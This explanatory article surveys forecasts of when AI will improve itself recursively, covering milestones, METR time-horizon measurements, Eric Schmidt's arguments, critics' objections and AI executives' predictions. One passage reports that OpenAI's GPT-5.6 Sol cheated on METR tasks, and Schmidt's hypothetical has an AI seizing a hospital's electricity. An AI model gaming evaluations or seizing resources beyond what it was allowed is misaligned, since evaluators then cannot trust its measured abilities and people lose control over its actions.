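# When will AI improve itself? Estimates by experts and executives

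## What recursive self-improvement is and what the forecasts count

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same work better. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s. It became a practical question for companies and governments in the mid-2020s, when AI systems began to write much of the software at the companies that build them. Executives, researchers and forecasters now publish dates for it that range from "already happening" to decades away, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they use the term loosely. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, notes that some leading AI companies apply the term whenever feedback from AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. Full RSI is the stronger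 form, a loop that runs with little or no human direction.

### From one machine to a workforce

The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions.

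Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so it leaves out the long period in which machines are good at some parts of research and poor at others. It also gives no reason to expect any particular speed. If improvements become harder to find, each machine might design a better one but take longer to do so than the machine before it. Economists now express this question as a growth equation.

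The current version of the idea involves a workforce of AI systems rather than a single machine. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge a company's effective research staff as they get better and faster at research, and the larger staff produces better AI systems. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

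Recursive self-improvement can happen through each AI model helping to build the next, without any program rewriting itself. A company that has just finished a model might run many copies as agents, programs that use a computer to carry out a task over many steps. The agents write training code, prepare data, run small experiments and report which changes helped. People choose the goals, decide which experiments get computing time and check the results. The company then trains a new model using the changes that worked, and the new model takes over the agents' jobs. This process improves the line of models and the organisation of people, agents and computers that produces them, while leaving the old model unchanged.

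Earlier technologies had such loops too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the work it could take over, so that as its share grows, each advance speeds up more of the process that leads to the next one. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, whereas factories and construction delay the use of a better chip by years.

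### The milestones

Forecasters predict dates for at least eight different milestones. "Research intern" is OpenAI's name for a system it announced in September 2026. The tests for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Milestone, weakest to strongest | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI writes most code | AI systems produce most of the code that a leading lab uses |
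| Research intern | A system carries out well-defined research tasks that people set |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding systems |
| Automated researcher | A system takes a research project from question to result; speakers use the phrase loosely |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
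| Full RSI | AI systems produce their successors with little or no human direction |
| Intelligence explosion | RSI makes AI progress much faster than before and keeps accelerating it |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks |

The AC and SAR tests are hypothetical choices, so a company could pass either without dismissing anyone. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an AC could replace a project's entire coding staff. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) was using the choice in the table. That test is easier to pass, because a company might prefer its coding systems to its engineers while the engineers still did things that no system could.

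A SAR differs from an AC mostly in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting their results. A lab with an AC can build any experiment quickly, but it doesn't have enough computing power to run them all, so the value of the extra coding depends on how well someone chooses among them.

The upper milestones describe different things, so they don't form a strict sequence. A SAR is a level of ability, full RSI is a way of working, and an intelligence explosion is a matter of speed. A company that had a SAR could still avoid full RSI by keeping people in charge of goals and approvals. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the economist-style modeller Tom Davidson separates the last two steps: AI may soon automate all of AI research, and progress may then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence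 for the other. In simulations by the AI Futures Project, getting from a SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stalls until more computing power arrives.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, has no fixed place in the table because people define it so differently. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The group uses a stricter term, "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and places it between SAR and superintelligence. AGI in a looser sense could come well before a SAR. A SAR could also come first, since AI research is largely digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work that AI companies know best.

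### Four statements that sound alike

A company target is a date by which a company plans to have built something, with no probability attached. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave mid-2032 as his median for full coding automation, with a 10% chance that it would happen by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would happen after 2085.

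Other forecasters choose a date and estimate the probability that the event will happen by then. Good did this in his remark about the twentieth century, and so did the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

A conditional forecast applies only if its condition is met. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also called for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, which would violate that condition. Their headline is a firmer claim about a stronger milestone, because it puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 and omits the condition.

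An invented forecaster shows how far apart honest answers can be. Ines works at an AI company that plans to have a SAR in 2028. She thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In that case she gives a SAR a 30% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 70% by the end of 2032. If governments or companies do slow it down, she gives 5% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2032. Her overall chances follow:

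- by the end of 2027: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%
- by the end of 2032: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

Ines can now give four reporters four different years for the same event without changing her mind. She can tell the first that the target is 2028, the second that there is a one in five chance by the end of 2027, the third that her median is 2029 if nobody slows down, and the fourth that her median is 2032.

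A forecast may also report the single most likely year instead of the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when the probability has a long tail of later years.

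### Time horizon, uplift and pace of progress

Three measurements recur in the arguments for these dates. The time horizon rates the tasks an AI system can do by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. One way to write the curve is

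chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply the chance falls, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and the human comparison is closer to a new hire or freelancer than to someone who knows the project. An agent's success rate varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

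In March 2025 the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, was around 50 minutes. By February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The June result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even less reliable because the model cheated on tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these three estimates robust.

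METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this rapid improvement but warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and again found exponential growth in some capabilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

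The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. The LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the older analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The weakest step is inferring a milestone from a horizon. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an AC, or whether any finite one would.

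Uplift is how many times more productive a worker is with AI tools than without them. An engineer who finishes six hours' work in three has an uplift of 2 on that work. An uplift of 1 means the tools make no difference, so the August forecast estimates how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. On this scale, a rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling, and a rise from 2 to 3 is another. Much of the evidence is self-reported, and people may overrate the help they get.

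The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities rise compared with an earlier period. It usually changes much less than uplift does. Suppose half of a project's time goes into writing code and half into waiting for experiments. If engineers code twice as fast, the total time falls by a quarter and the project runs 1.33 times as fast. To make it run 1.7 times as fast, they would have to code nearly six times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The estimate drew so much attention because doubling the pace of progress is a much larger finding than an uplift of 2 among engineers would have been.

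### Where things stood in December 2026

AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading labs, and OpenAI had announced its research intern, but full RSI had not arrived. People still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* had reported in August. Even the earliest November forecasts placed the SAR in the future. Models still fell short in research taste. For the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, a routine task for its own researchers, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

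## Language, agency and reasoning: Eric Schmidt's argument and the objections

Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and now advises governments and companies on AI. He also owns roughly 1% of Anthropic, according to *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026). Since 2025 he has presented an argument for early RSI that he calls the "San Francisco Consensus", because everyone he knows in that city believes it. He usually describes it as their view and distinguishes it slightly from his own, so readers can easily mistake a date he is reporting for his own estimate.

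### The argument step by step

No single talk contains every step, so the list below combines a July 2025 talk in Paris, described in Sadki's *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*; a December 2025 talk at Harvard, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*; and a March 2026 conversation at the Abundance Summit, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in full.

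1. AI systems can understand and produce ordinary language, so people can instruct them and they can instruct one another.
2. With memory added, they become agents that carry a job through many steps.
3. They can now reason, which means working forward and backward through a problem and spending far more computing power than a quick answer needs.
4. More data, chips and electricity keep strengthening these abilities, and the gains haven't levelled off yet.
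5. Programming and mathematics improve fastest, because a computer can check the answers and needs no data from the physical world.
6. AI research also has clear measures of success, so a company can give it to AI agents and run as many as its electricity supply allows.
7. The agents speed up AI progress, which produces better agents. This is RSI, and superintelligence follows within a few years.

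Schmidt explains agency with the example of building a house. One agent finds the land, another works out the planning rules, another designs the building and chooses the contractor, and another sues the contractor if the house doesn't work. Each agent takes in language, consults its memory and produces language. Schmidt thinks every process in business and government has this form.

Schmidt illustrates how the abilities work together with the example of a young programmer at a start-up he is involved with. The programmer writes a description of the software he wants and a test that it must pass. He starts the system at seven in the evening and goes to bed, and it finishes at about four in the morning. Schmidt estimates that the same job would have taken him ten programmers and six months at Google. Without the test, the system could not check during the night whether it was getting closer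 to what the programmer wanted.

Schmidt's step from agents to RSI rests on a thought experiment. A company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an AI research agent, and since agents need no housing, pay or HR department, it soon has perhaps a million of them. Chan and colleagues, as described above, reached a similar number more carefully. Schmidt leaves out the experiments, which also need computers and electricity, so a company can't use its whole supply to run agents. He also assumes that agents can measure their progress with a score. Much of AI research has no such score, so someone could accept everything Schmidt says about language, agency and reasoning and still reject his conclusion.

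### The essay and its different premises

Schmidt also set out the consensus in an essay of that name, dated 11 December 2025, in the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, a series on AI and society from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). Its premises differ from those in his talks. As quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Schmidt writes that most leaders of AI development believe that ever-larger models can keep driving rapid progress, that the timeline is much shorter than people used to expect ("with many now seeing superintelligence emerging within two to five years"), and that AI will bring humanity unprecedented benefits.

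Scaling is the only belief that appears in both the talks and the essay. The talks describe a mechanism and arrive at a date, while the essay lists the date as one of the shared beliefs. The belief in benefits has no bearing on whether RSI will happen. The essay's list leaves out language, agency and reasoning, and RSI appears later, as one of the things that would follow if the consensus were correct.

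Schmidt also expresses more doubt in the essay, *The San Francisco Consensus*, than in his talks. He compares the consensus to the Keynesian and Washington consensuses in economics, each of which mixed observable facts with ideology. He recalls that many people in Silicon Valley, himself included, were too optimistic about the internet in the 2000s. He acknowledges that some leading thinkers see no plausible route from today's language models to AGI, that many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace, and that Chinese developers care more about practical uses. He had already told an audience in Paris that agreement in San Francisco didn't make the consensus true.

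### Schmidt's dates

Schmidt has predicted dates for several different events, and the records of his statements vary in quality. Nikola, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, posted extracts from a 2024 Harvard talk. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore* (2025) contains an extract from an April 2025 talk. RAISE Summit, which organised the Paris talk, published a summary of it, *Eric Schmidt*. Two podcast interviews have transcripts: The Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025) and Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep206 eric schmidt feifei li superintelligence transcript* (2025), which was generated automatically.

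| Occasion | Event and interval | Whose estimate | Calendar years | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2024 | AGI in "the next few years", superintelligence some years later | Schmidt | No year given | Extracts, Nikola |
| April 2025 | AGI in 3 to 5 years | San Francisco | 2028–2030 | Extract, Special Competitive Studies Project |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence within 6 years | San Francisco | By 2031 | Same extract |
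| Paris, July 2025 | "The entire world will change" in 2 to 6 years, 3 on average | San Francisco | 2027–2031, average 2028 | Quotations, Sadki |
| Paris, July 2025 | The same change in about 6 years | Schmidt | About 2031 | Summary, RAISE Summit |
| Paris, July 2025 | Superintelligence within a decade | Schmidt | By 2035 | Quotation, Sadki |
| Podcast, July 2025 | Specialised AI "savants" in every field within 5 years | Schmidt | By 2030 | Transcript, The Singju Post |
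| Podcast, November 2025 | Superintelligence in 3 to 4 years | San Francisco; Schmidt expects longer | 2028–2029 | Automatic transcript, Moonshots Podcast |
| Harvard, 1 December 2025 | AI that learns on its own within 4 years | Unclear | By late 2029 | News report, The Harvard Crimson |
| Essay, 11 December 2025 | Superintelligence in 2 to 5 years | Many AI experts | Late 2027 to late 2030 | Quotation, Wladawsky-Berger |
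| Abundance Summit, March 2026 | Superintelligence in 2 to 3 years | San Francisco | 2028–2029 | Transcript, The Singju Post |

The date forecast in San Francisco barely moved between July 2025 and March 2026. Three years from July 2025 is mid-2028, and two to three years from March 2026 is early 2028 to early 2029, so the interval shrank mainly because time passed. The April 2025 figure for superintelligence, "within six years", looks later, but it is an outer limit and is consistent with an arrival in 2028.

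Schmidt's own date is harder to follow. When the interviewer in the July podcast asked him about predictions of an intelligence explosion in 2026 or 2027, he replied that San Francisco's dates were "probably off by one and a half or two times". Multiplying the three-year average he had given in Paris by those factors gives four and a half to six years, or 2030 to 2031, which fits the six years in the organiser's summary. In November he still expected superintelligence to take longer than people in San Francisco did. At Harvard in December he gave a figure of four years, and the Harvard Crimson's report leaves unclear whether this was his own estimate or San Francisco's. His own date would have become about two years earlier, whereas San Francisco's would have become about one year later. In March 2026 he gave no figure of his own.

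Two later items suggest different timelines. In an interview with Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Schmidt said experts expect AGI in five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036, according to an October summary in Ukrainian, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026). In late November, a blog post by Mark (2026), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, attributed to him the statement that RSI "is Happening Now". The post consists of that headline and two links to social media, so it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

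### What Schmidt calls RSI, and when he would stop it

Schmidt has used "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. At Harvard in 2024 he meant a system that was learning on its own. In April 2025 he applied the term to something much weaker. He said research groups at OpenAI and Anthropic were using AI to write 10 to 20% of the code in their research programmes, and added, "That's called recursive self improvement." By that standard, recursive self-improvement began long before AI wrote most of the companies' code.

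By December 2025 he was using the strong meaning again, telling the Harvard audience that RSI "is not true today" because people still have to tell a data centre to learn. In March 2026 he said the test was whether someone could instruct a system to start, learn everything, discover things and report what it had learned. "That query doesn't work yet," he added. He had spent the previous week reviewing research on RSI and found that scientists disagreed about the method and that laboratory tests worked only in limited cases that were "kind of demos". The difference between his two statements from 2025 therefore reflects a change in his standard, from AI that helps with research to something close to full RSI, rather than a change in the technology. AI-written code was increasing throughout the year.

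Schmidt has linked the question of when to stop to the same threshold. In the 2024 talk he said people were safe as long as the system wasn't learning on its own. He imagined someone telling a computer to learn everything, and the computer discovering that it needs electricity and taking it from a hospital. He expected a serious regulatory response once RSI began. He also said "We're going to unplug them all" if computers started talking to each other in a language people couldn't understand.

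He has since become less sure that anyone could do so. At Harvard in December 2025 he said that somebody would have to say when things had gone too far, but that people didn't agree on where that point was. Three months later he said that no government or single company could stop or control AI development, and that he wasn't suggesting slowing it down. He wanted governments and experts from outside technology to shape it. He also thought the world might need a small disaster, comparable to Chernobyl, before the United States and China would sit down together, but stressed that he wasn't endorsing this.

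To manage rivalry between countries, Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed an arrangement modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which a country that races towards dominance in AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This gives governments a reason to hold back, but someone still has to decide what counts as going too far. The start of RSI is a particularly hard threshold to use if the person proposing it has placed RSI both before and after April 2025.

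### Language without a model of the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, rejects the argument's basic premise. A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in vast amounts of text. LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the world for this training to produce human-level intelligence. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes of visual data, roughly 50 times the amount of text used to train a typical large model.

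In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun instead proposed building AI around a world model, a component that predicts how each possible action would change a situation, so that the system can try out plans internally before it acts. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that pursues this approach. He agrees that machines can reach human-level intelligence, but disagrees with the San Francisco view Schmidt describes that larger language models will get them there.

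LeCun also has a mathematical argument against producing long answers one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off the set of correct paths, and that the model can never get back. Then

chance that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct about 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens almost never, which would make long reasoning unworkable.

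The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are permanent. A reasoning model can detect a contradiction, go back and try another route, and an agent can run its code and read the error message. The formula also fits recent results in physics poorly. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the correct final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics. Several of its answers first counted as wrong, until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions. If each solution ran to 10,000 tokens, the formula would require an error rate of about two per million tokens. More plausibly, the model makes mistakes and repairs them.

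The claim about world models needs a different kind of evidence, which Kenneth Li and colleagues provided in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or explaining the rules. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered this internal representation of the board, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. So predicting text can produce a model of what the text describes, at least for a world as small as a game board. The physics results suggest that language models also handle mathematical descriptions of the physical world very well.

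In March 2026 Schmidt said that current robots could not do the skilled assembly work at his rocket company, and would not be able to for a long time. The researcher Ege Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would control robots to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. LeCun's objection therefore still counts against the claim that AI will soon do everything people do. It counts much less against RSI, because an AI system can write training code and analyse experiments without hands. Physical skill would start to matter if progress came to depend on building chip factories and power stations faster.

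### Agents that don't learn on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, made the best-known case against early agents in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. The industry was calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy expected a decade of agents. He wanted a system that people could employ like an intern. Existing agents couldn't use a computer well enough, and they couldn't learn continually, so they forgot what a user had explained by the next session. He expected such problems to take about ten years of work.

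He had just written nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot from start to finish, and had found coding agents of little help. They kept misinterpreting his unusual design as a more conventional one, and they added a lot of unnecessary code. This experience was relevant to RSI because if agents were good at ordinary software but poor at code nobody had written before, they would be weakest at the work that improves AI.

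Karpathy also argued from his years with self-driving cars that going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. An impressive demonstration, in his view, shows only that a company has reached 90%.

Karpathy himself partly answered the point about coding. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write about 80% of it in December. In March he released *autoresearch*, a small project in which an agent changes the training code of a language model, runs a five-minute experiment, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. The agent worked for about two days on nanochat, the same program that agents had been unable to help with a few months earlier. It found about twenty improvements that together cut the时间 needed to train a model of a given quality by about 11%. This was a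 small version of the loop in Schmidt's argument, although Karpathy had supplied the goal, the code and the score.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, 3D modelling and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

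A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months counts against the claim that useful agents would need ten years of work. The argument about reliability still stands, because an agent that fails on nearly six projects in ten hasn't reached even the first nine, or 90% reliability. When an agent produces a bad building plan, the freelance client has to notice the problem and find someone else.

An AI company can get more out of an unreliable agent than that client can, because it can try again. If five attempts were independent, an agent with a 41% success rate would produce at least one good result 93% of the time. But failures tend to cluster on the same tasks, as METR's GPT-5 results showed, and someone still has to pick out the good attempt. If an automatic test can do this, as in *autoresearch*, the company can mostly make up for low reliability by paying for more attempts, but if an expert needs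 several days to judge the result, the company is limited by its experts' time.

The objection about continual learning has been tested least. Each project in the Remote Labor Index starts from a fresh brief, so an agent can score well without remembering anything from the previous one. An employee who has spent two years in a research group knows which ideas have failed and why. An agent may be able to get some of that knowledge from written notes, but how much is still unknown.

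### Reasoning about something new

Critics of AI reasoning usually accept that the systems solve hard problems but question how they do it. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of what it has to learn. By this definition, a chess program that has played millions of games may be very skilled without being very intelligent.

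Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid into the second and apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. Language models did very badly for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 using a very large amount of computing power. Chollet called the result a genuine advance. In March 2025 he released a harder set, on which leading models scored in the single digits. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on that set.

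In March 2026 Chollet's foundation released a new test made up of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover both the goal and the rules. Frontier models scored below 1% at launch. Scores on the previous test rose from single digits to above 80% in less than a year, so a low score at launch is a poor indication of how long the gap will last. Erdil doesn't expect full automation before about 2040, but Patel reports that he predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on the Steam platform.

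The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples but fail to apply abstract rules beyond them. In 2025 he drew on *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. The models solved small versions but failed on larger ones, although the same simple rule solves them all. Marcus concluded that the models hadn't grasped the rule.

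Critics of the study replied that it partly measured whether models would write out very long answers. The researchers required the models to list every move, and the shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. A model allowed to use a computer can write a few lines of code that solve any version. Marcus thinks this supports his position, since he has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic tools such as ordinary programs.

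Mathematics is a harder test, because nobody can look up the solution to an open problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the explanation that AI succeeds because it is good at searching for counterexamples, which takes more persistence than insight. A proof found with AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, in November 2026.

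These results rule out the strong form of the objection, that language models only recombine solutions they have already seen. They also contradict the forecast in Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), but they are easier to reconcile with his views on design. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Marcus recommended something close to this combination of a neural network that proposes ideas and a symbolic program that verifies them. But this gives no reason to expect RSI to arrive later, since AI companies can use such tools and already do.

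Chollet's point about efficiency holds up better. The mathematics results show what the systems can do after training on far more text than any mathematician could read in a lifetime, but not how quickly a system could learn a field from only a few examples. TheoPhysEval cost under $3 per problem, for calculations that would typically take a world expert up to a day, but that is the cost of using a skill, not of acquiring it. The difference matters for RSI in areas where data is scarce. A company can generate endless programming exercises, but not endless examples of a new approach to AI turning out to be right, because each one may take months and a great deal of computing to confirm. Chollet has also argued that science already improves itself recursively without exploding, partly because discoveries become harder to make.

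### Schmidt's own doubt

Schmidt has his own objection to the consensus. In the November 2025 podcast he argued that a computer with all the knowledge of 1902 couldn't invent relativity. He said creative people often know one field well and realise that a mechanism from it will solve a problem in another. This kind of work requires changing the objective along the way, whereas developers train AI systems against fixed objectives. A mathematician can also build on yesterday's proof, but a model can't quickly learn from its own results, which is close to Karpathy's complaint. Searching every possibility by brute force would take too much computing power, so Schmidt concluded that superintelligence would probably need "another algorithmic breakthrough". He used the 1902 example again in his Norges Bank interview, even though AI had by then solved ten difficult mathematical problems within a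 month.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised a related doubt when she shared the stage with Schmidt in November. The host, Peter Diamandis, suggested that AI might be able to "solve everything" within five years, and Schmidt thought this likely. Li disagreed and offered to bet on it, arguing that much of science consists of asking the right question and that people would keep finding new questions.

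The results of 2026 support Schmidt's argument about how fast AI solves problems but barely affect Li's argument about questions. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and everyone knew what would count as a proof. The physics calculations were well defined by design. Khanna, Putterman and Song came closer to leaving the creative work to AI. In November 2026 they posted a fast algorithm for connecting a network at the lowest cost, and wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. But computer scientists had set that problem decades earlier.

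AI research includes both kinds of work. The speed of a training run can be measured, and agents already make training runs faster. Deciding to use a year of a company's computing power on a different kind of model is more like the problem facing a physicist in 1902. In METR's November trial, the models did poorly at a much smaller task of this kind, designing a useful evaluation. Full RSI requires AI systems to make such decisions well, unless faster work on problems with measurable results is enough to produce a system that can.

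## What the leaders of AI companies predict

Schmidt mostly repeats what others in the industry believe, but the leaders of AI companies give their own dates, and they have seen models that people outside their companies haven't. Some of their dates have already passed. The table lists their main statements up to early December 2026, with intervals such as "one to two years" converted to calendar dates.

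| Name | Date said | Milestone | Year | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | "Larval" RSI | Already under way | Description of the present |
| Sam Altman | June 2025 | AI that finds novel insights | 2026 | Forecast ("likely") |
| Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | Research intern | September 2026 | Company target |
| Altman and Pachocki | October 2025 | Automated researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
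| Jakub Pachocki | October 2025 | Superintelligence | Before late 2035 | Possibility |
| Sam Altman | July 2026 | "In the singularity" | Now | Description of the present |
| Jakub Pachocki | September 2026 | RSI | No year given | Expectation, if development continues on its current path |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Forecast |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | Models as capable as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | 2027–2029 | Forecast, 70–80% confidence |
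| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI does most or all of a software engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Possibility |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI builds its next generation autonomously | January 2027 to January 2028 | Possibility |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI research with no human involved | 30% by end of 2027, over 60% by end of 2028 | Probabilities |
| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | December 2025 | Decision on whether to let AI train itself | 2027–2030 | Forecast |
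| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | AGI | 50% by 2030 | Probability |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | 2025 | Forecast ("probably") |
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | The same | 2026 or 2027 | Forecast |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2025 | AI writes most code for Meta's AI research | April to October 2026 | Forecast |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | AI automates most office tasks | February to August 2027 | Forecast |
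| Richard Socher, Recursive | December 2026 | RSI | No year given | Description ("on a spectrum") |

### OpenAI's two targets

In Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* (2024), Altman called the prospect of AI that makes better AI "really scary" and said OpenAI wasn't pursuing it, according to an extract in *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement*. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), however, he wrote that scientists were reporting two or three times their earlier productivity, and that perhaps the most significant use of AI was to speed up AI research itself. He said this was already "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but not the same as an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. The claim was true but set a low bar, since using computers to design better chips would also count as a larval version.

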